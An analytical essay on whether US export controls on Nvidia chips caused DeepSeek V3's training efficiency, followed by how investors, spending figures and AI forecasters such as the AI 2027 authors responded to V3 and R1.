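DeepSeek trained V3 on a chip that Nvidia had slowed down so that it would be legal to sell in China. Some commentators concluded that the US export rules had backfired, because a shortage of good chips had forced a Chinese company to train models more efficiently. If the shortage led to V3's efficiency gains, companies with plenty of chips may have overlooked them, and the field may have been improving more slowly than V3 suggests. If the gains would have come anyway, V3 is more representative of the field's progress.

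### The chip rules from 2022 to 2026

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China on 7 October 2022. The rules covered Nvidia's A100 and its successor, the H100, because these chips combined high computing power with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House of Representatives committee called a "degraded version" of the H100. According to Zhao and colleagues, Nvidia cut the speed of the links between chips in the same server from 900 gigabytes a second to 400, and made the chip slower at 64-bit arithmetic, a high-precision format that language models barely need.

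According to *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary by two researchers at the policy institute RAND, the Commerce Department realised its mistake within a month but did not ban the H800 until October 2023. Chinese companies therefore had about a year to buy it.

Nvidia then designed the H20. Lennart Heim, one of the two RAND researchers, describes this in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* as a familiar game in which new chips appear just below each new limit. The 2023 rules did not limit memory speed, so Nvidia gave the H20 the fastest memory available. According to RAND, the H100 has 6.7 times the computing power of the H20. The H20 is therefore poor for training but good for running models, which depends more on memory.

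The Trump administration required licences for the H20 in April 2025, then said in July that it would grant them. By 2026 the debate was about the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory. Sales to China need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export office. IFP, a Washington think tank, argued that making H200s for China in 2026 would very probably take manufacturing capacity away from American customers, and it proposed questions for the bureau to ask applicants. The 2026 rules were formally looser than those of late 2023, because a licensed buyer could get a better chip than the H800.

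### How DeepSeek got its chips

| Chip | Status under the US rules | Evidence that DeepSeek had it |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Banned from October 2022 | DeepSeek acknowledged owning some in September 2025; RAND reports a cluster of 10,000 |
| H800 | Legal until October 2023 | DeepSeek reports training V3 on 2,048 |
| H20 | Legal when V3 and R1 came out | SemiAnalysis's estimate |
| H100 | Never legal to sell to China | SemiAnalysis's estimate and US officials' claims, which Nvidia disputes |

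The A100s came first, and RAND says DeepSeek acquired them before the restrictions began. DeepSeek did not exist until July 2023, so the buyer was presumably its owner, High-Flyer. DeepSeek acknowledged in the supplement to its Nature paper on R1 that it had A100s and had used them for early experiments.

H800s were legal to export to China for about a year, and Amodei thinks DeepSeek's were probably shipped before the ban. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives a working speed of 160 gigabytes a second for the links inside each server. That is close to the H800's limit of 200 in each direction and far below the H100's 450, so V3's final run probably used H800s.

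The dispute is about H100s, which the United States has banned from sale to China since they came out. Amodei therefore reasons that any H100s DeepSeek owned must have been smuggled. In June 2025, US officials told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained large volumes of them after the controls took effect. Nvidia, which has a commercial interest in the matter, replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Neither side published evidence that outsiders could check. If DeepSeek had H100s, they would have helped with its experiments, which its published GPU-hours leave out.

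### Four explanations

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, made the best-known case that scarcity forced DeepSeek to innovate. He argued that its design decisions "only make sense if you are constrained to the H800". His main example was DeepSeek's custom communication code, which its engineers wrote in PTX, a more basic set of instructions, instead of CUDA, Nvidia's standard software platform. The code managed the part of each chip that they had set aside for moving data. Thompson thought that a company with H100s would have bought a bigger cluster and skipped most of this work. American laboratories had spent little time on such optimisation, he wrote, because Nvidia kept selling them better machines.

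Amodei denied that the controls were the main cause. He thought DeepSeek's resources were not far below those of American companies, and he credited its efficiency to very talented engineers. His evidence was that DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Hopper chips, which he guessed was within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had. But only about 20,000 of those chips were H100s or H800s, the types suited to training. Amodei's comparison implies that xAI's Colossus cluster had 100,000 to 150,000 chips, or about five to seven times as many as DeepSeek had for training.

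RAND attributes DeepSeek's success to gaps and delays in the controls. DeepSeek bought A100s before the rules existed and H800s before the government closed the loophole. RAND suggests that early access to so many A100s may explain DeepSeek's efficiency, which is nearly the opposite of Thompson's theory. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, who estimated DeepSeek's mix of chips, also describe a large supply.

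RAND argues that if the government had acted faster, DeepSeek would have had to train V3 on a chip like the H20. The chips DeepSeek used each have 6.7 times the computing power of an H20, so it would have needed about 13,700 H20s to match V3's cluster, or more than a year to complete the 57-day run on 2,048 of them. These estimates assume that DeepSeek would have used the same share of either chip's computing power.

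In 2024, before V3 came out, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The remark is good evidence that DeepSeek felt a chip shortage, although a founder may also find it useful to blame outside obstacles. It does not support Thompson's claim that the shortage made DeepSeek more efficient, because a company that lacks chips can simply do worse.

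RAND disputes the idea that export controls backfire. Scarce compute may encourage a company to look for savings, but it also limits the experiments it can run to find them. If having less compute led to better innovation, RAND argues, poorly equipped start-ups would lead the field. That doesn't follow, because the effect might depend on how much compute a company has. A company with almost no chips can't run the experiments, but one with several thousand can, and may also have good reason to economise. DeepSeek could have been in that middle range.

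### Which techniques respond to the H800?

Thompson's claim is easier to test one technique at a time. The H800's slow links would have encouraged DeepSeek to reduce communication between chips, while having a limited number of chips would have encouraged it to reduce computation.

Thompson says the H800 has much less memory bandwidth than the H100, but Zhao and colleagues list only slower links between chips and slower 64-bit arithmetic. If Nvidia had cut the memory bandwidth, DeepSeek's latent attention, which saves memory when a model generates text, would look like a response to the export rules. But latent attention saves about as much on an H100.

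| Technique | Problem it addresses | Did the H800 cause the problem? | Would it help on H100s? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding tensor parallelism | Slow links inside a server | Yes | Less |
| Custom communication code | Moving data between servers and chips | Partly | Yes |
| Four-node limit | Slow network between servers | No | Yes |
| DualPipe | Chips waiting for data | Mostly no | Yes |
| 8-bit training | Slow arithmetic, memory use, traffic | No | Yes |
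| Mixture of experts | Number of operations | No | Yes |
| Latent attention | Memory use when generating text | No | Yes |
| Multi-token prediction | Training signal per token | No | Yes |

DeepSeek's clearest response to the slow links was to avoid tensor parallelism in training. This technique splits a single matrix calculation across several chips, which then have to exchange partial results in every layer. Zhao and colleagues say that DeepSeek avoided it because the H800's links made it inefficient. To fit the model in the chips' memory without it, the engineers discarded some intermediate results and recomputed them when needed, and they moved a running average of the parameters into the servers' ordinary memory. These measures worked around the slow links but did not make V3 cheaper than it would have been on an H100.

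The four-node limit looks at first like another response to the H800, and Zhao and colleagues present it as one. But it relieves the network between servers, which the export rules had not slowed. A calculation in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* shows how little the slower internal links mattered here. They carried 160 gigabytes a second against the network's 50. In the time the network takes to deliver a token to a server, the internal links can therefore pass it on to

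160 / 50 = 3.2 experts

V3 sends each token to 8 experts, an average of 2 per server when the token visits four servers. DeepSeek's researchers note that V3 could have used up to 13 experts per token without adding communication time. The H800's links between GPUs within a server therefore had capacity to spare for this traffic, and faster links would not have sped it up. H100 servers commonly use network cards of the same speed as DeepSeek's, so limiting each token to four servers would have helped there too.

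The same reasoning applies to DualPipe, which lets chips compute while they wait for data, mostly mixture-of-experts traffic crossing the network. DeepSeek's researchers say DualPipe helps even models with little communication, but their formulas show only a tiny gain over the best earlier schedule.

It is harder to judge whether export controls led to the custom communication code. The code forwards data between the network and the internal links, and Zhao and colleagues say the difference in speed between the two made it complicated. That difference would have been larger on H100s. Their request that chip makers build dedicated communication hardware also concerns current servers in general. The H800 did give DeepSeek less room for waste, but a company training a similar model on H100s would have faced much the same problem. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss* similarly says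 that H800s perform about as well as H100s for DeepSeek's kind of work.

Working around slow communication also took research time. Zhao and colleagues describe an 8-bit number format they designed to compress the data sent between chips. It stores values on a logarithmic scale, and in tests on models of about 7 billion parameters it was more accurate than the standard 8-bit formats. DeepSeek never used it, because converting numbers to and from the format could increase the communication work by 50% to 100%.

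Even where export controls shaped DeepSeek's engineering, they mostly affected how well it used its chips, and that work only brought it level with Meta in operations per GPU-hour. V3's advantage in training compute came mainly from its mixture-of-experts design, so slow links between chips can't explain most of the algorithmic progress in V3.

### Could a shortage of chips explain the mixture of experts?

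Export controls more plausibly limited the number of chips DeepSeek could use. DeepSeek designed V3's network to connect up to 16,384 GPUs, but Zhao and colleagues say that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over two thousand. This is DeepSeek's most direct statement that government rules limited its hardware, although the paper does not specify which rules.

A full cluster could have done eight times as much computation in the same period. At V3's efficiency, that is about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. An unrestricted DeepSeek might therefore have used the same methods to train a much larger model. Thompson also expects that it would have used a bigger cluster, but thinks it would then have stopped optimising.

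A company that can't run more operations has a strong reason to get more out of each one, and a mixture of experts does that. But the H800's slow links between chips favor a dense model, because a mixture of experts needs far more communication. If DeepSeek had designed V3 around the H800's weaknesses, it would have had reason to avoid a mixture of experts.

Other companies' choices give mixed support to the scarcity theory. Meta had plenty of H100s and chose a dense design for Llama 3.1 405B because it was safer to train. This is Thompson's best example, since Meta had enough chips to tolerate wasted operations. However, Google used mixtures of experts in 2020 with no shortage of chips, and Thompson mentions that people believe GPT-4 used one too. Alibaba faced the same export rules as DeepSeek but made Qwen2.5 72B a dense model. DeepSeek trained dense models of 7 and 67 billion parameters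 under those rules before it published its mixture-of-experts design.

Companies with few chips don't clearly have a stronger incentive to find efficient methods. A method that halves the compute saves $2.8 million on a $5.6 million run and $50 million on a $100 million run, so the company that spends more gains more from finding it. Thompson would answer that a rich company can buy chips instead of searching, but it can also do both, and Amodei says that every frontier company regularly finds such savings and spends them on better models. The chip shortage may have influenced when DeepSeek adopted a mixture of experts and how far it pushed the design, but the evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that DeepSeek would otherwise have ignored the design.

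### How much compute does it take to invent a method?

The argument that export controls slow innovation assumes that new methods take a lot of compute to develop. Peter Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, measured how much they take in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, including ones inherited from earlier versions of those models. For each innovation, he added up the operations used to train every model in the original paper and recorded the speed of the hardware.

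Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no operations to develop, because they were faster ways of doing mathematically identical calculations. Researchers needed many chips to test some of these, but only briefly. Among the other 27, the compute used per innovation grew 2.5x a year (95% confidence interval 1.9x to 3.4x), and the speed of the hardware used grew 2.1x a year.

Barnett then estimated that limiting researchers to the compute used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of the 36 innovations, as would limiting them to hardware equal to eight H100s. He concluded that US export controls were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because their existing hardware is probably sufficient.

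The table shows his figures for the innovations that DeepSeek developed, together with the study at Meta that introduced multi-token prediction.

| Innovation | Developer | Operations in the published experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-token prediction, original version | Meta | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| Multi-token prediction, V3's version | DeepSeek | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| Latent attention | DeepSeek | 1.6 × 10²³ |
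| DeepSeekMoE | DeepSeek | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Test of fill-in-the-middle training, in which a model learns to complete a gap in a text | DeepSeek | 8.6 × 10²² |
| Load balancing by a bias | DeepSeek | 2.8 × 10²¹ |

DeepSeek's five entries total about 5.4 × 10²³ operations, or 16% of V3's pretraining. V3's cluster could have done them all in about nine days at its pretraining speed, so chips were not an obstacle to any one of these ideas.

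A large part of V3's efficiency came from researchers who were not under export controls. DeepSeek developed only 5 of the 17 innovations Barnett lists for V3. He warns that companies tend to cite their own work, so even that share is probably too high. A company with abundant chips did the original research on multi-token prediction, which took more compute to develop than any other innovation in his catalogue.

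The catalogue is weaker evidence of how much compute it takes to find innovations, because Barnett counted only published experiments. His totals leave out failed ideas, unpublished trials and later work to check that a method holds at larger scale. A company with ten times the chips can test ten times as many ideas and keep the few that work. His estimate also leaves out closed models and everything after pretraining, including the method that produced R1. He thinks it plausible that strict limits would steer researchers towards innovations that need less compute, but he did not test this. If his trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ operations and hardware equal to a thousand H100s, so the controls may matter more for future ideas than they did for DeepSeek's.

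### Savings that appear only at scale

Some methods may take little compute to invent but help only in large models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), the full paper from Josephson's group, defines an improvement as compute-dependent if it helps little or even hurts in small models but helps a lot in large ones, and as compute-independent if it gives a similar gain at any size.

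The researchers first estimated gains from published results. They put the gain at 20x to 50x for the transformer and 7x to 11x for mixture of experts, and classed both as compute-dependent. They put it at about 1.7x for each of two compute-independent improvements. The 11x for mixture of experts is the ratio of GPU-hours between Llama 3.1 405B and V3, so it also reflects every other difference between the two models. The 7x comes from an earlier comparison by Google researchers and is more reliable.

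Next they trained small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each. They changed one component at a time and calculated

gain = steps the baseline took / steps the changed model took to reach the same loss

A value above 1 means the change saved compute. If a changed model never reached the baseline's final loss, they instead compared how long each model took to reach the changed model's worse final loss.

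| Change | Type | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a layer | Independent | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary embeddings, which encode word positions | Independent | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| FlashAttention, which reorders the attention calculation | Independent | 1.06x | 1.00x |
| All three together | Independent | 3.48x | 1.80x |
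| Multi-query attention, whose heads share keys and values | Dependent | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention, which skips some earlier tokens | Dependent | 0.52x | 0.96x |

FlashAttention doesn't reduce the number of operations but cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320.

The researchers read these results as support for their split between compute-dependent and compute-independent methods. The split is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The compute-dependent methods improved with model size but never beat the baseline, so the experiment did not show the large gains that define the category. The compute-independent methods lost about half their combined advantage when the model doubled in size. Both models were also tiny, and the researchers estimate that the full-size one needed about 600,000 steps to finish training.

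If Sanderson and colleagues are right that the biggest gains require large training runs, this counts against the scarcity theory. A company short of chips should concentrate on improvements it can find and use at small scale. But DeepSeek found in its own tests that V3's largest saving grew with model size, and it could exploit that saving because it had enough chips to train a very large model. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that export controls can slow progress but not stop it, since they restrict large runs but leave smaller improvements within reach.

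### What happened after 2024

Events since R1 are a rough test of these views. Thompson feared that the bans would create stronger competitors in the long run. RAND argued that controls need time to work, and Amodei predicted that the difference in chips would widen with the next generation of clusters. Chinese companies should have closed the gap if scarcity reliably produces better methods, and fallen further behind if it mainly hurts them.

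The gap between the best open and closed models has changed little so far. Epoch AI first measured it at about three months and later at about four, a difference small enough to depend on when particular models were released. Most of the leading open models in this period were Chinese, so the gap is a fair but imperfect proxy for China's position. Epoch AI forecast that the compute gap would soon widen. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, said the ability gap might already be growing. He knows the difficulties of running a Chinese AI company, but he also has an interest in better access to chips.

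DeepSeek released V4 in 2026, more than two years after the ban on the H800, so the controls had not stopped it from developing new models, as RAND's argument about delays might have suggested they would. But V4 can't show whether DeepSeek would have done better with more chips. Its researchers could build on two more years of other people's published work, and the lag behind American models would also stay stable if Chinese companies learned from those models as fast as they improved. US policy also changed several times in this period, restricting the H20 and then allowing it again, so these years are not a clean test of strict controls.

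### What would settle the question

We can't observe a DeepSeek with the same people, budget and goals that was free to buy H100s from 2022 onwards. If scarcity drove V3's algorithmic progress, this hypothetical DeepSeek would have needed more training operations than the real one to reach V3's scores. If it had needed about the same number, or fewer because it could run more experiments, the controls did not cause that progress. Operations are a better measure than GPU-hours here, because an H100 cluster might save hours through faster communication without any better method.

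Nobody can rerun DeepSeek's history without export controls, but researchers could approximate that experiment by comparing many companies. They would need each company's chip supply before and after October 2023, and the number of operations used to train its models relative to the trend for their date. If scarcity drives efficiency, the companies that lost the most access to chips should have improved the most afterwards. Alibaba and DeepSeek chose very different designs under the same rules, but a fair test needs more companies and reliable figures for their chips, which most keep secret.

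DeepSeek's own records could settle the narrower question of when and why it turned to mixtures of experts. It published the DeepSeekMoE paper in January 2024, less than three months after the US government banned sales of the H800 to China. The paper reports many training runs, including one of a 145-billion-parameter model, so the project had probably begun while DeepSeek could still buy H800s legally. If so, the ban could not have prompted it, although the company may already have been short of chips or expecting tighter rules.

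## How did forecasters and investors revise their expectations?

V3 and R1 could have changed people's expectations about how fast algorithms improve, how far China lags behind the United States, how much companies will spend on compute, and when much stronger AI will arrive. People can revise one of these expectations without revising the others. For example, someone who thought V3 was exactly on trend could still be surprised that a Chinese company had trained it, and someone who thought progress had sped up could expect companies to buy either more chips or fewer.

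Investors were the fastest to revise their expectations, and their revisions concerned spending. DeepSeek's models caused little change in published forecasts. Some forecasters had already allowed for models like V3 and did not consider it news. Others had never forecast anything that V3 was relevant to, so their lack of revision is not evidence that V3 was on trend.

### Why Nvidia's shares fell

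Nvidia's shares fell about 17% on 27 January 2025. According to Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI, the popular reasoning was that better algorithms let AI companies "do more with less", so they would need fewer high-performance chips. If a share price is proportional to expected profits, investors cut their estimate of Nvidia's future profits by about a sixth. The true revision may have been smaller, because uncertainty also lowers share prices and some people sell only because others are selling.

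The timing suggests that investors reacted more to publicity than to new information about training costs. DeepSeek had published the $5.6 million figure a month earlier. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis add that Google had released a reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a month before R1 and at a lower price. It beat R1 on the three benchmarks Google reported but received little attention. If cheap reasoning models were bad for Nvidia, investors already had a reason to sell in December.

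Patel and colleagues also complained that the story had reversed within a month. People first worried that larger training runs had stopped producing better models, then that algorithms were improving too fast, and both were supposedly bad for Nvidia. But the two worries are compatible, because companies do need fewer chips if extra compute no longer adds much ability and better methods reduce the compute needed for existing abilities. Investors who sold Nvidia shares therefore had to assume that larger models would not be worth building, and V3 was no evidence for that.

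Amodei called the fall "baffling", since he expected companies to spend any savings on training better models. Four days after the fall, Patel and colleagues reported that DeepSeek's models had already raised demand for Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips enough to affect their prices. That is plausible, because R1 was free to download and companies needed chips to run it, but a few days of prices are weak evidence about the long run. Patel and colleagues also told readers not to be shocked if costs fell another fivefold by the end of 2025, a rate of about 5.8x a year, which is somewhat faster than the 4x they quoted as usual. They expected costs to keep falling and AI companies' total spending to keep rising.

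### Barnett's case that cheaper training raises spending

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, responded to the sell-off by citing the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase its total consumption. Barnett agreed that spending would rise but thought the analogy was poor. Most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency reduces total use, because the extra demand is too small to cancel the saving. Greater efficiency has often increased water use, while more fuel-efficient cars have mostly just saved their owners money. No economic law determines whether efficiency will raise or lower total use in a new market.

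He proposed looking at the elasticity of substitution instead, a measure of how readily buyers switch between AI and other goods when their relative price changes. Barnett treats algorithmic progress as a fall in the price of AI. In the standard textbook form, the effect on spending is

spending on AI / spending on everything else = k × p^(1 − σ)

where p is the price of AI relative to other goods, σ is the elasticity and k is a constant. Suppose the price falls to a tenth. If σ is 1.5, spending on AI relative to everything else rises 3.2-fold. If σ is 0.5, it falls to about a third of what it was. At exactly 1, it stays the same. Economists call AI a gross substitute in the first case and a gross complement in the second.

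Nobody had measured σ for AI, so Barnett turned to the history of computing. The economist William Nordhaus found that the inflation-adjusted cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers rose as the price fell, from a negligible share of the economy in 1959 to about 1% of GDP by 2000. After the dot-com crash the share declined, although computation kept getting cheaper. Barnett attributes the decline to saturation, since a person who already owns a mobile phone gains little from a second one, however cheap it is.

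AI was still in the rising phase. Spending on compute had grown more than a thousandfold during the deep learning era, while algorithmic progress steadily cut the compute needed for any given result. Barnett gives two reasons why the two would go together:

- The performance effect: a better algorithm makes a large training run more worthwhile, because the same compute now produces a more capable model.
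- The substitution effect: cheaper AI services lead customers to buy more of them. If AI can replace other inputs such as human labour, total spending rises even though each unit costs less.

Because Barnett expected V3's main techniques to keep working at the largest scales, he thought they would encourage bigger runs.

Under his argument, the sellers would be right if AI stalled at roughly the level of existing chatbots. Nearly everyone would eventually have one, and a method that halved the compute would mostly halve the bill. But if AI learned to do most human work, companies could rationally spend on it what they spend on wages. Wages and other labour income are about 60% of US GDP, compared with about 0.6% for computing hardware, so spending could rise a hundredfold.

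The history he cites shows that efficiency doesn't always reduce spending. It is weaker evidence that efficiency raised spending, because spending could have grown for other reasons, such as the discovery that larger models were better. His argument depends mostly on his forecast that AI will open up new uses faster than the old ones saturate, and V3 was not evidence for or against that forecast.

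### What companies spent afterwards

Tom's Hardware (2026) reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies' capital spending was about $410 billion in 2025 and that they planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, an increase of 77%.

Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario discussed below, projected worldwide spending on AI data centres. It was published in April 2025, ten weeks after Nvidia's shares fell. The table compares his projection with the four companies' capital spending, which includes some things other than AI and leaves out other companies. The 2024 figure for the four also comes from Dean.

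| Year | Dean's projection for AI data centres worldwide | Capital spending of the four companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $270 billion | $226 billion |
| 2025 | $400 billion | About $410 billion |
| 2026 | $600 billion | About $725 billion (planned) |
| 2027 | $1 trillion | Not yet known |

By Dean's count, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta had announced plans to spend a total of $320 billion in 2025. They spent about 28% more than that, if the announced and actual figures cover the same things.

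Dean based his forecast of computing capacity on the supply of chips. He expected chips to become 1.35x more efficient each year and factories to produce 1.65x more of them, which together give about 2.25x more capacity a year. The bottlenecks were memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to processors. The calculation doesn't depend on how efficiently anyone trains a model, so DeepSeek gave him no reason to lower his forecast. He assumed that buyers would want every chip the factories could make, which investors had doubted.

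By mid-2026 the evidence on demand supported him. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) that the price of renting an H100, a chip introduced in 2022, had risen 50% since December 2025. Computing usually gets about 30% cheaper a year, and the world's supply was tripling annually, so demand must have been growing even faster than supply.

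These figures show that the sellers were wrong about the next two years, but they don't prove Barnett's mechanism. To test it, we would need to know what companies would have spent if algorithms had stopped improving in 2024. They might have spent less, because the models would have been less useful, or more, because each model would have needed more chips. Spending could also have risen because the companies were competing with each other and because reasoning models use a lot of compute. Chips had also become more expensive to rent, so part of the increase may have paid for higher prices instead of more computing.

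Revenue is a better test of the substitution effect than capital spending, because it measures what customers pay for AI instead of what companies hope to earn from it. Wiblin says that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew at an annualised 700% in the first half of 2026, so it nearly tripled in six months. That fits an elasticity above 1. But the models also improved a lot, and customers will buy more of a better product even at the same price, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the growth came from lower prices.

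It is also too early to say the spending was justified. Wiblin estimates that the data centres the industry is paying for in 2026 need to bring in about $600 billion a year to earn a good return. OpenAI and Anthropic were on course for combined annualised revenue of over $200 billion by the end of the year. If revenue stalls well short of $600 billion, computing after the dot-com crash will be the better comparison.

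### How far behind was China?

DeepSeek changed opinions about China more clearly than opinions about algorithms. Two RAND researchers, for example, wrote that better algorithms had halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months for twelve years, and that recent efficiency gains were "following predictable industry trends". But in the same commentary they said that the American algorithmic advantage "has weakened for now".

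Amodei separated the two questions in the same way, and thought it geopolitically significant that the company was Chinese. He put the lag at 7 to 10 months, but neither he nor RAND gave an earlier figure for comparison, so the size of any revision is unknown.

Both expected the chip shortage to hold China back in the longer run. Patel and colleagues also thought the gap would widen, but because they expected followers to take longer to catch up once the leaders had learned to scale reasoning training.

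Some readers drew broad conclusions without giving figures. *The Game Board has been Flipped*, a post for people working on AI safety, lists DeepSeek among seven developments that should make them reconsider their plans. The list has a separate entry for the expectation that powerful AI will arrive sooner, so the post treats DeepSeek as a change in the strategic situation, not as the reason for the earlier dates.

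Dean's published numbers for China measure compute, not how many months Chinese models would lag. He expected the country to keep about 12% or 13% of the world's AI computing capacity until the end of 2027. He also expected the share devoted to building advanced general AI to rise from 2% or 3% to 12% as China merged its efforts into a national project. He lists ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu as the large Chinese chip owners, but not DeepSeek.

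### AI 2027 and the rate of algorithmic progress

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and rapidly improves itself. It was probably the most widely discussed forecast of that year. Its leading Chinese developer is a fictional company called DeepCent, a name that presumably combines DeepSeek and Tencent. The scenario therefore reflects DeepSeek's new standing, but its forecasts depend little on what V3 cost to train.

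In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement on the speed of AI progress, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) start with a "superhuman coder", an AI that programs as well as the best engineer at an AI company but faster and more cheaply. They estimate how long human researchers alone, with no increase in training compute, would need to get from there to an AI that matches the best human researchers. Their median is 4 years, assuming the first superhuman coder doesn't already match them. They then estimate how much AI would speed up the work, from 5x at the start of that period to 25x at the end. A simulation combining these estimates gives a median of about 0.3 years.

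Kokotajlo and Lifland chose the 4 years by judging which skills would be missing and how hard they would be to train. These steps don't use the yearly fall in compute requirements, which is what V3 is evidence about, so Kokotajlo and Lifland could have held the same view whether V3 was on trend or far ahead of it. Amodei, by contrast, had a view of the yearly rate and said V3 matched it.

Amodei wrote that his forecast had always factored in the expected cost reductions. This is hard to check because he gave his guess of 4x a year in the same essay, after V3 had come out. He did not name DeepSeek as a reason for raising the older figure of 1.68x.

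A month after *AI 2027*, Eli Lifland considered the yearly rate of algorithmic progress in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025), a set of rough notes for updating the scenario's forecasts. He compared V3 with GPT-4 and got more than 2.8x a year, a lower bound because V3 scored better. This was one of about ten pieces of evidence. Another comparison, between a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, gave about 30x a year on one benchmark. Lifland remarked that R1 did extremely well for its compute but did not turn that into an estimate.

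After weighing everything, he estimated about 4x. He raised this to 6.3x to allow for methods whose benefits grow with scale, but warned that he was highly uncertain about the adjustment. V3 was a lower bound well below his final figure, so it can't have pushed that figure up. He excluded distilled models because he wanted to forecast what the leading companies could do.

Later estimates, including those by Aaron Scher at MIRI and Anson Ho at Epoch AI, were higher. Scher's revision comes closest to being caused by DeepSeek, because his data include V3 and R1, but they also include models from many other companies.

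### A bet that V3 seemed to have settled

V3 also came up in an online argument about the *AI 2027* forecasts. A critic doubted that the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls reliably over periods longer than about a year and a half, and had offered to bet on it. A defender of fast progress proposed a different bet, that within two years of GPT-4's release in March 2023, some model would match it on agentic tasks, such as fixing software over many steps, with a tenth of the compute. The defender then said that V3 and R1 seemed to have met those terms already, but later corrected the saving from tenfold to about sixfold.

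The critic rejected the example, arguing that GPT-4 was not an efficient model and that starting the comparison with it exaggerates later progress. The critic added that V3 might have benefited from undisclosed distillation. The critic also considered the compute saving too small, since progress at 3.5x a year should reduce compute about ninefold over 21 months. The critic thought the forecasts implied an even faster 4.6x a year, or about 14-fold over the same period. The defender replied that people generally considered GPT-4 efficient for its time, that competitors had taken a while to match it, and that V3 was substantially better.

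The last point matters most. V3 used about a sixth of GPT-4's compute, so it falls short of these rates only if the two models were equally good. V3 would have to be as good as a GPT-4 trained with 1.5 times the compute to meet the 3.5x rate, or 2.4 times the compute to meet the 4.6x rate. Both are plausible given how far V3 beat the original GPT-4. The proposed bet required only that the later model perform "similarly well (or better)", regardless of how much better, so it could not settle the disagreement about the rate.

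A similar bet could have tested the trend if it had specified a model, a benchmark and a date before V3 came out. Once both sides knew V3's results, they were arguing about how to interpret a comparison instead of predicting anything.

### Dates for much stronger AI

A year after R1, Amodei had hardly changed his forecast that AI smarter than almost all humans would arrive in 2026 or 2027. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "more capable than everyone" might be one to two years away, or early 2027 to early 2028, which overlaps with his earlier range and runs slightly later. He is the clearest case of a forecaster who had published a date, considered V3 and saw no reason to revise it.

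Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, reports that the forecast for the first strong general AI on Metaculus, a site that combines many people's predictions, moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 a year later. This is weak evidence that forecasters did not take DeepSeek as a sign of much faster progress. Two forecasts a year apart can't show what happened in the weeks after R1, and other news could have outweighed a small effect from DeepSeek.

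Wiblin thinks OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3, made people expect powerful AI sooner in early 2025. Then it became clear that training on mathematics and coding did not make models much better at messier tasks such as booking a flight. More than two-thirds of the improvement seemed to come from letting models think for longer, which is expensive every time someone asks a question. Reinforcement learning also turned out to need enormous compute relative to what the models learned. R1 used reinforcement learning too, so it may have contributed to the early excitement, although Wiblin's explanation doesn't involve DeepSeek.

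In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt judged general AI before 2029 substantially less likely than he had before. He had thought a large increase in reinforcement learning might bring very fast progress in 2025, but progress was only somewhat faster than usual.

OpenAI announced o3 while the survey behind AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) was still open, and forecasts submitted afterwards were generally more optimistic about AI's abilities. The comparison is imperfect because late respondents may have differed from early ones, but it ties a change in forecasts to a date. The forecasts discussed here include no comparable before-and-after evidence for V3 or R1.

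The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. According to Wiblin, its first model had not fully allowed for new improvements becoming harder to find, and correcting this moved its dates one to two years later. In early 2026 the dates moved earlier. The project reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than do without it.

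The project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) explains that it added a method based on coding uplift, or how much AI speeds up programming, because its forecasters were less uncertain about the uplift an automated coder would imply than about the length of task it could complete. They also judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the speed that *AI 2027* had predicted. These changes concern how much AI helps programmers, not how much it costs to train a model to an existing standard.

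Expectations elsewhere shifted for similar reasons. Wiblin attributes the shift to coding agents that became reliable at the end of 2025 (above all Claude Opus 4.5), fast-growing revenue, and the increasing length of tasks that models could complete. He admitted that his explanation for the later dates forecast in 2025 had been badly timed. By July 2026 he also thought that letting models think for longer had contributed less to progress than people had believed, which removed one of the reasons for the later dates.

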